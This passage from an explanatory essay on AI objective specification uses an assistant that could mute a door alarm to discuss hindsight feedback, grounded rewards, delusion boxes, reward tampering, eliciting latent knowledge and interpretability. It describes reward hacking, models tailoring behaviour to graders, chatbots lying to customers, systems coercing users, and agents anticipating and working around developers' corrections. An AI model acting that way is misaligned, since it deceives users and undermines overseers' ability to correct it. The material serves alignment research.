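| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar increase on a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, and in choices between equally good programming styles. The trend comes from a single training run, and the stronger models of late 2026 have had safety training that these versions lacked. Højmark and colleagues also found that models trained to cheat on programming tests became more sensitive to the grader's preferences. In one such model, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

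None of these graders was reporting an experience, but the result matters for any attempt to fix training by collecting better ratings. If a model has learned to give graders whatever they want, more accurate ratings will improve its behaviour while it expects someone to rate it, but they won't necessarily give it a goal that lasts when nobody is checking.

### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for feedback after the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its consequences, and the advice itself influences that prediction. A shop's chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by making customers too optimistic. In their method, called hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the customer does next and what happens as a result, and the evaluator sees this before giving feedback.

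Their argument compares two averages. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation and s a possible state of the world, such as a television having a certain resolution. EU(s, z) is the customer's expected utility if the world is in state s and the customer acts on z. In simplified notation, the two values are

foresight value = sum over s of b(s | z) × EU(s, z),

hindsight value = sum over s of P(s | w) × EU(s, z).

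Here b(s | z) is the customer's probability for state s after the conversation, and P(s | w) is the probability of s given the simulator's information, w. The conversation influences what the customer buys, so it affects both values through EU, as it should. Only the foresight value also depends on what the conversation leads the customer to believe about the product.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. Liang and colleagues value a purchase that meets the requirement at up to 1, a purchase that doesn't at −1, and buying nothing at 0. If the chatbot falsely says that one of the televisions has 8K, and the customer is 95 percent sure this is true, buying the cheapest television that supposedly has 8K has a foresight value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9.

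| What the chatbot tells the customer | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the televisions has 8K | Buys it | 0.9 | −1 |
| None of them has 8K | Leaves | 0 | 0 |

The lie scores 0.9 higher than the truth under immediate feedback, but 1 lower under accurate hindsight. A more persuasive chatbot could make the customer 99 percent sure and raise the lie's foresight value to 0.98, but the hindsight value would still be −1.

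The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly gives the television 8K resolution in 10 percent of its simulations, the lie has a hindsight value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, which is still worse than the truth. But the chatbot must not be able to raise this 10 percent by talking, so designers have to keep the conversation out of the information the simulator uses to determine the television's features.

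The separation is incomplete because evaluators in this method see both the simulated outcome and the original conversation, so a charming chatbot could still get some credit for its charm. But it can no longer persuade an evaluator that a television has 8K if the evaluator has just seen the customer unpack it and find that it doesn't.

Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight feedback gets closer to the true comparison as the simulated period gets longer. If rewards at each step vary by at most D and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping after N steps changes the difference between two policies by at most

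γ^(N+1) × D / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, the total return can vary by 10. The bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, so a short simulation might miss a lot when harm builds up slowly. The proof covers only consequences that come after the simulation stops, not errors in the simulation itself.

### The shopping study

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. In the shopping task, one chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. With hindsight simulation, the rating fell to 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18.

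They then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people across ten scenarios. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight simulation. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the service right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

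| Average result | Standard training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Immediate ratings were nearly the same for both chatbots, so a company that relied on them would have seen no reason to prefer either. Yet customers of the standard chatbot would have done better on average by buying nothing, which has a utility of 0. Their immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility, while those for the other chatbot did, so first impressions were more informative when the advice was more honest.

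The differences in hindsight rating, utility and regret are much too large to attribute to chance, and they show that hindsight training can produce a more useful shopping assistant. The experiment did not test training on human hindsight, because a language model provided the feedback during training. In a separate study, Liang and colleagues compared the language model's preferences with those of 30 people. Its preferences matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, but ten is a small number and all of the scenarios involved shopping.

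The participants also needed 8K resolution only because the instructions told them to, and nobody had to live with the television. This makes true utility easy to calculate, but it assumes an answer to the question that is difficult in Ana's house. The study assumes that customers want a product with certain features, and treats their satisfaction as evidence of whether they got it.

### Outcomes that nobody discovers

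A hindsight rating is still a report of how things seem to someone, only later, so it misses anything the person hasn't learned by then. In one of Liang and colleagues' own examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $770 and $950 both had them, but the chatbot trained with hindsight simulation said the $950 model was the only match. The customer bought it, and because its racks were adjustable, nothing that happened afterwards would reveal the mistake.

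Under Liang and colleagues' scoring rule, this purchase scores 770/950, or about 0.81, instead of 1. They attribute the failure to what they call partial hindsight, in which the evaluator learns only about the product the customer chose. With oracle hindsight, the evaluator learns about all the products. This is possible in a simulated shop, where the designers have a complete list of features, but few people find out what would have happened if they had taken different advice.

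In Ana's house, the evaluator might not see even the outcome of the choice she made. Suppose the assistant has muted the alarm and a burglar tries her door one night in a thousand. If the designers simulate 100 nights, there is about a 90 percent chance that no burglar comes. The evaluator would then see Ana sleep well and wake up content every night, and would probably rate muting the alarm as highly as repairing the lock.

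Running more simulations would help account for the burglar, but it wouldn't help if Ana wants the door secure even on nights when nobody tries it. The designers could show the evaluator the bolt as well as Ana's morning. The evaluator would then be judging a fact that Ana might never learn, which is right on the state reading but not on the experience reading. Designers therefore take a position on what the user wants when they decide what a simulation reveals.

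Lang and colleagues' account of apparent return also applies to hindsight ratings. These ratings reflect a longer series of observations, but those observations may still leave some states indistinguishable. Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem from this one because theirs concerns predictions of what will happen after the conversation. The two problems can occur together, as when a customer overestimates a product before buying it and never discovers what is wrong with it afterwards.

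Later ratings also change how long a deception has to last. An assistant trained on immediate ratings can get a good score by telling a false story that the user sees is false the next morning. If Ana rates it a week later, she must still believe the story then. This rules out many crude lies, such as the false bookings in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which users would have discovered sooner or later. But it doesn't penalise deceptions that users never discover, so training could favour those over crude lies.

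### Errors in the simulator

Simulated hindsight depends on the quality of the simulation. When Liang and colleagues replaced their large simulator with the small model they were training, the shopping assistant's true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12. That is still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback, which suggests that the method can tolerate quite a weak simulator, at least when an outcome depends on a short list of product features.

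They rightly argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors through what it says to the user, because the errors don't depend on that. But it can still benefit from them through its advice. If the simulator overrates one brand of lock, for example, the assistant will earn higher scores by recommending that brand. It can do this without deceiving anyone, and an evaluator who sees only the simulated outcome can't detect it.

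Feelings may be harder to simulate than facts about a television. Predicting whether a new lock will make Ana feel safe requires knowing how she reacts to the sound of the bolt, or whether she still thinks about last year's burglary. A language model can easily write a plausible morning for her, but it may not match what she would experience. Liang and colleagues suggest adding models of individual users, but these would be limited by the same shortage of personal data as individual reward models.

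Developers could also wait for real reactions. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses people's follow-up messages, such as a complaint that the assistant was supposed to answer only yes or no. The method gives the model the original conversation together with the follow-up and calculates how likely each word of its earlier answer now is. If a word has become less likely, the method treats this as evidence that the word contributed to a bad result.

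This form of hindsight doesn't require inventing a future or asking users to press buttons. It works well for mistakes that people notice at once, like an answer in the wrong format. But Ana's next message after the alarm goes quiet would probably be "Thanks, that's better", which would give the model no evidence of a mistake.

### How an experience felt and how people remember it

On the experience reading, Ana only wants to feel safe, so the assistant could ask her the next morning how the night felt. Her answer would depend on her memory of the night but not on the state of the bolt.

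The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished two things such an answer might measure. Experienced utility is how good or bad each moment feels as it happens, which can be added up over an episode. Remembered utility is how good or bad the whole episode seems in retrospect. The two can differ because people looking back on an episode give extra weight to its most intense moment and its last one (the peak-end effect) and little weight to how long it lasted (duration neglect).

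Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) demonstrated this in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* by asking 32 students to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. Asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 students chose the long one because it ended less painfully, even though it involved more pain overall.

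A reward model trained on these choices would reach the strange conclusion that keeping a hand in cold water for another 30 seconds has positive value, and that a longer dip would be better still. A return is a sum over time, like Kahneman's total of experienced utility, and the two trials are identical for the first 60 seconds, so the model has to explain the students' preference by the last 30. With β = 1, a preference of 22 to 10 corresponds to a difference in return of ln(2.2), so the model would give those 30 seconds a value of about 0.79.

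The same thing could happen to Ana. Suppose the door is locked but the alarm is sending false warnings, and she rates her unease at 8 out of 10. After an hour, the assistant can either stop the warnings or make them quieter for another hour, which would reduce her unease to 4.

| What the assistant does after an hour | Total unease | Average of the worst and last moments |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the warnings | 8 | (8 + 8)/2 = 8 |
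| Makes them quieter for another hour | 8 + 4 = 12 | (8 + 4)/2 = 6 |

If Ana's memory follows the peak-end pattern, she will remember the second night as less unpleasant, even though it included everything bad about the first night plus an extra hour of unease. An assistant trained on the answers she gives the next morning would learn to let the warnings continue.

Memory may sometimes be the right thing to measure. A holiday lasts two weeks and people may enjoy remembering it for decades, so a traveller could reasonably choose one that will leave better memories over one with more pleasant hours. But someone who says "I want to feel safe tonight" is asking about how they will feel during the night. The answer to "How did it feel?" is likely to describe the memory, so a designer who wants to know about the feeling would have to ask while it lasts. In Ana's case, that could mean waking her,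 which would interrupt the sleep she was being asked about.

Ana's answer could also depend on what she learns afterwards. If she finds out in the morning that the bolt was broken, she may say that the night was awful, even though she slept calmly through it. Similarly, in the shopping study, satisfaction with the standard chatbot fell by 1.09 points after the conversation, once buyers knew what they had bought. Ana's answer would be a poor record of how she felt during the night, but good evidence that she had wanted the door to lock.

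## Objectives over measurements and world models

A rating records how things seem to the person giving it, whether during the evening or a year later. Some designers therefore try to base the objective on something other than impressions. They can reward a system for what instruments measure, or for what its own world model implies about the door. A more ambitious approach is to search the world model for a part that represents what the user cares about.

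### Rewards from measurements

An expert who approves a proposed training plan does so before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" and argue that it limits what a system can learn, because the system can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which come from the environment after the system has acted. For a system that designs materials, the reward could be a measurement of tensile strength.

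People's reports of taste, tiredness or pain also count as grounded, because they describe the effects of the system's advice. A grounded reward can therefore measure both feelings and physical properties, such as those of a steel bar.

No single signal suits every request, so Silver and Sutton sketch a scheme with two levels. A neural network computes a single-number reward from the system's interactions with the user and the environment. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asks to "improve my fitness", or on exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. At the lower level, the system learns by trial and error to increase this reward. At the upper level, the user's reports of satisfaction adjust how the network selects and combines the signals. A small amount of human feedback can direct a lot of learning because measurements are plentiful.

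Suppose Ben asks an assistant to improve his fitness. The reward is a weighted average of three signals, each scored from 0 to 1. One signal is his resting heart rate, and a slower rate scores higher.

| What the assistant does | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | Ben's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades Ben to walk every day | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Improves |
| Attaches his step tracker to a paint shaker | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Unchanged |
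| Uses the shaker and drugs Ben to make him sleep and slow his heart | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Gets worse |

If only steps count, the paint shaker earns 1.0 and walking earns 0.6. Ben misses his tracker and complains, and the upper level changes the weights until all three signals count equally. Walking still earns 0.6, but the shaker now earns only about 0.57, so the correction has worked. It doesn't work against the drugs, which earn 1.0 whatever the weights are because they raise every signal to its maximum.

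### Raising the signals without the fitness

The paint shaker example comes from Byrnes (2025), *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He also imagines an assistant that forces its user to do cardio training on pain of death, and one that threatens whoever runs the Spanish exam. He calls the set of reward functions the upper level can choose from a "100-dimensional snake pit", and argues that the upper level doesn't help if all of them lead to behaviour like this.

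Silver had discussed the danger on a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He suggested that if a system told to make paperclips began to distress people, their feedback would lead it to optimize a different combination of signals, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that a system could also get more favorable feedback by coercing people or altering them so that they gave more signs of happiness.

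A further defence of Silver's proposal is that it only needs people to notice bad behaviour and correct it before it does serious harm. The reward function doesn't have to stay safe however hard a system optimizes it. The correction can include adding inputs to the network, such as a record of the drugs Ben has taken, so that the reward can put walking ahead of the drugs. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming those goals, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

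Byrnes agrees that this kind of correction works today. Developers train a system, watch what it does, and if they dislike the result, switch it off and change the reward. He expects this to fail once a system can plan well enough to anticipate the developers' intervention and work around it. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will find a bad reward function before the system can stop them from changing it, and neither argument settles that question.

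The problem in Ana's house is simpler and can arise even if the system doesn't resist correction. Distress signals protect people only from harms that distress them, and Ana would report being content after every muted evening.

Even a correct reward function might not produce the intended goal. Many reinforcement learning systems choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking the drug would be rewarding, but they have learned to judge it a bad plan. That is good for the people, but an agent that did the same would be pursuing a different goal from the one its designer wrote into the reward function.

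### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau generalized the paint shaker example in 2011. As *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) explains, they imagined a *delusion box*, a device with which an agent can change its own observations. Normally, the agent receives the observation o that the environment sends. With the box, it receives d(o), where d is any function it chooses, including one that turns every observation into the one with the highest reward.

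Ring and Orseau argued that three kinds of agent would use the delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own observations. A reinforcement learning agent would use it to receive the maximum reward, an agent with a goal defined by its observations would use it to make the goal appear achieved, and an agent rewarded for predicting its observations would use it to make them predictable. A fourth kind, rewarded for observations it had considered unlikely, wouldn't use the box consistently. This makes sense, because an agent learns little from a signal it has written itself.

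For the reinforcement learning agent, let P be its probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. The maximum reward is 1. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box if

P > rP + (1 − P), or P > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.7, it will use the box once it is more than about 77 percent sure that the box exists. It can become almost certain by exploring.

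The command that mutes Ana's alarm is a small delusion box. It changes what her phone shows, and also changes the assistant's reward if that reward depends on her phone.

### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard proposed his alternative after considering how he thinks about his dogs. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs in his mental model of the world rather than about what he could see, so he had a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model inaccurate. Watching a film didn't confuse him, because he knew it was make-believe.

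An agent with a *model-based utility function* works in two steps. It first learns a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. It then calculates utility from the model's hidden states, which it has to infer. Hibbard's formula is

u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) × u(h, z).

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and z is one possible history of the model's hidden states. On the right, u(h, z) is the utility the agent would assign if it knew that z had occurred. In the house example, let z be whether the door is secure, with a utility of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The formula then reduces to the probability that the door is secure, given everything the assistant has done and seen.

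The history has to include the assistant's actions. Suppose the door is secure on 80 percent of quiet evenings. An assistant that considered only the phone would assign every quiet evening a utility of 0.8, even when it had muted the alarm itself. An assistant that also considered its mute command, and knew the bolt was broken, would assign a muted evening a utility of 0.

An agent with an accurate model can't expect to raise its estimate just by interfering with its observations. Suppose the assistant calls the locksmith, whose repairs succeed 70 percent of the time. If the alarm stays on, the assistant will later estimate the probability of a secure door at 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, for an average of 0.7. If it also mutes the alarm, the phone will be quiet either way and the assistant's estimate will stay at 0.7.

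The model can change as the agent learns, so Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), defines utility as a function of the entire history. For example, if the assistant discovers that the app froze a month ago, it can lower its estimates for all the evenings since.

Designers who define utility over states still have to choose the right part of the world, because the phone is also part of the world and "quiet" is one of its states. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the inner state of the world from the agent's self-delusion. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has no incentive to delude itself. But if utility equals the reward the agent receives, the best possible state is one in which a delusion fixes the reward at 1.

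The same paper distinguishes this direct form of wireheading from a subtler kind, in which an agent still learning its utility function shifts the evidence towards functions that are easier to satisfy. Ana's assistant might do this by talking to her in ways that made her sound as if she wanted only a quiet night.

### The incentive in one diagram

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), use causal influence diagrams to find such incentives. The diagrams have arrows from causes to effects. A system can have a reason to influence something as a means to a higher score only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to the score. One diagram can show two ways to score the house:

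```
action ------> door ------> state score
   |             |
   |             v
   +---------> phone -----> appearance score
```

The action can affect the phone directly, by muting the alarm, or through the door, by getting the bolt repaired. Both paths lead to the appearance score, but only the path through the door leads to the state score, since no arrow runs from the phone to that score. If a quiet phone or a secure door is worth 1, the average scores are as follows.

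| What the assistant does | Appearance score | State score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Gets the lock repaired | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mutes the alarm | 1 | 0 |

The assistant can't read the state score from an instrument, so it has to predict the score with its model. When it considers muting the alarm, the model predicts a quiet phone and a broken bolt, and the score depends only on the bolt's condition.

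When the example covers several evenings, the diagram needs another arrow, from the phone to the assistant's next action. The phone is then on a path to the state score, because the assistant can use the alerts to decide when to call the locksmith. This gives the assistant a reason to keep the alarm accurate for its own use.

An objective defined only over the door's state doesn't give the assistant a reason to keep Ana informed. If the assistant could monitor the bolt through another sensor, it would lose nothing by muting her phone. That is acceptable on the pure state reading, but on the perception reading Ana wants to feel safe *because* the door is secure. A score for this would need to include the causal path from the door, through the phone, to her feeling of safety. Muting the phone would lower the score because it breaks that path.

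### What designers have to specify

The arrow from the door to the state score requires someone to tell the assistant what in its model counts as the door. Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much the designers know about the environment. If they know it completely, as in chess, they can write the utility function directly in terms of a finished model. If they know nothing about it, they can't define a model-based utility function. They know something about the physical world, so they can write specifications that the agent matches to structures in the model it learns. To specify a person, for example, they might supply a name, an address and some photographs.

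The agent may find nothing in its learned model that fits the specification, in which case it either fails or keeps searching. Hibbard also allows for an initial period in which the agent explores to improve its model before pursuing its main goal. He shows with two examples that model-based agents can avoid deluding themselves, but acknowledges that the examples don't prove this for a broad class of agents.

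A specification can also pick out the right variable in a model that is wrong about how that variable changes. Suppose the assistant tries an unfamiliar command and the alerts stop. A model in which the command repairs the bolt and one in which it silences the phone both predict this history perfectly, so the choice between them depends on which the assistant considered more probable beforehand. In Hibbard's scheme, a model's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to write it down. If the repair model is three bits shorter, it starts out 2³ = 8 times as probable. The assistant would then use the command to try to secure the door, even if the command only silences the phone.

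A bolt sensor could correct the mistake. If the sensor is right 95 percent of the time, a reading of "open" is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely under the silencing model as under the repair model. After one such reading, the silencing model is 19/8, or about 2.4, times as probable as the repair model. So an agent with an objective about the world still depends on measurements, but it uses them as evidence instead of trying to maximize them.

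In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how to build a system that robustly pursues goals about its environment when everything it learns comes through its sensors. They called this research question "environmental goals".

A mistaken specification might also be hard to correct later. Hibbard proves that, under some common assumptions, a model-based agent won't choose to modify its utility function, so it won't replace its goal with an easier one. But if the designers specified the garden gate when they meant the front door, the agent would have no reason of its own to fix the mistake, and might resist when they tried.

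### Finding the variable a person cares about

A specification can work only if the system's model contains something that matches it. In a 2020 essay on what he called the *pointers problem*, John Wentworth argued that this is hard to guarantee because human values depend on latent variables in people's own models of the world. A latent variable is part of a model that explains observations but is not directly observed. Ana, for example, can only infer "security" from a click, a handle that won't turn and a street with few burglaries.

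The assistant's model may divide up the world differently. It might track the bolt's position to a tenth of a millimetre, the battery voltage and the moisture in the door frame, but have no variable for security. If the bolt catches in a frame too rotten to hold it, the assistant needs to know whether the door counts as "locked". Ana's model has never included a distinction between a bolt that catches and a door that holds, so her past feedback doesn't contain the answer.

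Using Ana's beliefs as the objective would avoid the need for a translation, but it would bring back the original problem, because the assistant could simply make her believe that the door was secure. She wants the door to *be* secure, in her sense of the word, according to the best available information about the world. To pursue that, the assistant has to combine its knowledge with her concept of security.

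Sometimes nothing in a more accurate model matches the concept. A patient in 1600 might have asked a physician to balance their humours, the four fluids that people then thought controlled health. No such balance exists, but the patient presumably wanted it for their health, so a modern doctor can treat the illness instead. This requires knowing why the patient wanted the humours balanced. The problem is harder if Ana wants her late grandmother's spirit to be at peace in the house, because she may have no further purpose for the assistant to serve.

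Most requests aren't like this. People and language models use the word "locked" for much the same doors, and Wentworth has himself argued that very different learners may settle on many of the same concepts. This is a good reason to be optimistic that a system will share our concept of a locked door. But a system can use a word correctly in conversation without using the same concept to choose its actions, so designers need a way to check which concept it acts on.

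### Two reporters with the same answers

One way to check is to ask the system what it knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, explains why the answers might be unreliable. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action. The predictor might forecast that, after one of these actions, a thief will take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. A person who watched only the predicted video would approve of that action.

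The designers therefore train a second part, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters could do well on those cases. The *direct translator* answers from what the predictor represents about the diamond. The *human simulator* answers with what it predicts a person would conclude from the video.

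In Ana's house, the question would be "Is the door secure?"

| Evening | What Ana would conclude from her phone | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bolt works and the phone is quiet | Secure | Yes | Yes |
| The bolt is broken and the phone shows an alert | Not secure | No | No |
| The bolt is broken and the alarm is muted | Secure | No | Yes |

More examples of ordinary evenings can't separate the two reporters. Mislabelled examples are worse, because they favour the human simulator. If 1 percent of the training evenings had a muted alarm and Ana labelled them "secure", the human simulator would match all of her labels and the direct translator only 99 percent, so training would count the translator's honest answers as errors. This problem is related to the ambiguity theorem, since both arise when people's feedback depends only on what they can see.

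Designers could also try to favour the direct translator by preferring simpler reporters. But if the predictor's concepts are very different from a person's, translating them might be more complicated than simulating the person. Designers could instead prefer reporters that need less computation, but the predictor may already represent what people believe, in which case simulating them would take little computation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a method that would work even in the worst case, and could imagine a way for each of their proposals to fail. Such counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in a real system.

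### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate some of a language model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives the model's activations at a certain point and writes a description of them. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, and by the end these captured between 60 and 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

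This avoids one of the reporter's problems. Other methods train a model on questions about activations that researchers can already answer, so it has to generalize to questions whose answers nobody can check. A reconstruction can be checked without knowing what the activations mean, and a description doesn't score higher for matching what a person would believe. But training doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it doesn't even require them to be readable, and the pair first had to be trained on summaries of text.

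The researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model's own. About half the time, the model switched to a mouse-related rhyme. In another case, an early version of the model replied in Russian to an English message. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

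The descriptions also contain false details. A description of a passage about a dynasty, for example, might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring points in the text are more likely to be true.

Checking a description against a model's beliefs is harder than checking it against a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know when a model suspected that it was being tested, but they had no direct record of its suspicions to check the descriptions against. They could show only that the descriptions mentioned tests more often during tests than during real use, and less often when the tests were more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the method detects something real. Developers could run a similar experiment in Ana's house by breaking the bolt on some evenings and muting the alarm on others. The activations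 might represent both the broken bolt and Ana's belief that the door is secure, so a useful description would have to distinguish between them.

Other tools have narrower targets. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading out the intermediate variables a model uses in its reasoning, though they present the results as preliminary. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a system earns reward by cheating, and trained detectors for it (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). Such a detector might catch an assistant muting the alarm even if no one had found the assistant's concept of a secure door, but it wouldn't catch an assistant that mistook muting for a repair.

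Two of the leading research teams no longer aim mainly for a complete account of how a model works. Google DeepMind's team explained its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now favours research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring models by reading their internal activity directly, which has become more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models.

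Tools for reading activations can help people investigate what information a system has, which is a more modest use than defining its objective. If the tools show that an assistant predicts a door's bolt will fail, an investigator can check the bolt. If developers instead rewarded the assistant whenever the description of its activations mentioned a secure door, training would favour any change that produced such descriptions, whether or not the door was secure.

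### When the goal is an experience

A patient who says "I want to feel less pain" usually wants the experience itself to change. An objective would be wrong for this patient if it ignored experiences or scored only the patient's reports. The experience is also a fact about the world, which the assistant has to infer.

| What the assistant does | Injury | Pain | Patient's report |
|---|---|---|---|
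| Nothing | Unhealed | Severe | Severe |
| Arranges a painkiller | Unhealed | Mild | Mild |
| Makes complaining tedious | Unhealed | Severe | Mild |
| Arranges a treatment that works only after months | Healing | Severe | Severe |

The patient's report is probably the best measured signal available, and replacing it with heart rate or hours of activity would make the objective worse. But the assistant could still lower reported pain by following every complaint with a long questionnaire.

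The causal diagram handles this case if pain replaces the door and the report replaces the phone. A painkiller acts on the pain, so it counts as a repair, while the questionnaire acts only on the report, so it counts as muting the alarm. The painkiller changes the experience of the person the agent is helping, whereas Ring and Orseau's delusion box changes the *agent's* observations, so the painkiller shouldn't be rejected as a delusion box just because it changes how things feel.

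It is harder to make sure that the assistant's model includes pain at all. Nobody can inspect a patient's pain as they could inspect the bolt, and a model that predicted reports directly from injuries and doses might fit the data just as well as one with a separate variable for pain. In Hibbard's scheme, the assistant would choose the simpler model, and a specification of "pain" might then match only the report.

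Patients, however, know more about their present pain than Ana does about her door, so a human simulator that predicted what an attentive, honest patient would say would usually be close to the truth. The two reporters give different answers when the patient can't describe their pain, as with a newborn baby.

Suppose a drug paralysed patients during surgery and erased their memory of the operation, but did nothing for the pain. They couldn't report pain at the time, and their hindsight ratings would be excellent, but on the experience reading they would still have been badly harmed. An assistant could account for this harm only if it had a model of which brain activity is painful, and researchers would have to build that model with evidence from patients who could say when it hurt.

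## Choosing and asking when the reading is uncertain

An assistant usually has to act before it is clear what its user means. When Ana says "I want to feel safe", the assistant can estimate how likely each possible meaning is and take those probabilities into account when choosing what to do.

### Words as evidence

The paperclip game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined is an *assistance game*, in which an AI system must serve a person's objective without being sure what it is. The system assigns a probability to each possible objective and treats what the person says and does as evidence. Ordinary preference learning fits a reward model and then optimizes it as though it were correct. A system in an assistance game is still uncertain when it acts, so it has a reason to ask questions and to avoid actions that would be terrible under a likely objective.

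Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.2 for the experience reading and 0.8 for the state reading. Surveys about illusions, such as Rowland's, could help set these numbers. The assistant also expects people who want only the feeling to say "feel safe" instead of "be safe" 60 percent of the time, and people who want a secure door to say it 35 percent of the time. After hearing Ana's request, its probability for the experience reading is

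(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.35) = 0.12/0.40 = 0.3.

The word "feel" has raised the probability, but the state reading is still more than twice as likely.

The 60 and 35 percent are assumptions about how people talk, and a learner can't easily check them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss the proposal that a system should learn people's biases along with their preferences. They cite a proof that a learner can't separate the two from behaviour alone, even if it favours simple explanations. The learner also can't rule out that someone is trying to get the opposite of what they want.

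### What a question is worth

The assistant can reassure Ana and leave the bolt alone, repair the bolt without telling her, or repair it and show her that it catches. Whichever reading is correct, the last option is slightly worse than the ideal for that reading, because it takes some of her time.

| What the assistant does | Experience reading (0.3) | State reading (0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
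| Reassures her | 10 | −10 | 3 − 7 = −4 |
| Repairs the bolt silently | 0 | 10 | 0 + 7 = 7 |
| Repairs it and shows her | 9 | 9 | 2.7 + 6.3 = 9 |

Showing Ana the repaired bolt is the best choice, although it wouldn't be if the assistant were certain of either reading. It remains the best choice as long as the probability of the experience reading is between 0.1 and 0.95, so the assistant's estimate of 0.3 can be badly wrong without changing the choice. Including the perception reading, on which Ana wants to feel safe because the door is secure, would strengthen the case for showing her the bolt.

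Now suppose the assistant cannot show Ana the bolt. Its best action without asking is the silent repair, worth 7. If it could ask Ana what she meant and get a perfect answer, it would reassure her on the experience reading and repair the bolt on the state reading, for a value of 10 either way. Asking is therefore worth up to 3. When the assistant can show her the bolt, a perfect answer raises the expected value only from 9 to 10. If asking meant waking Ana, which would subtract 2 from the value, the assistant should ask in the first situation and make the repair without asking in the second.

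When an assistant is unsure what someone means, it should look for an action that is acceptable under every likely reading. It should interrupt them with a question only if the likely readings require different actions.

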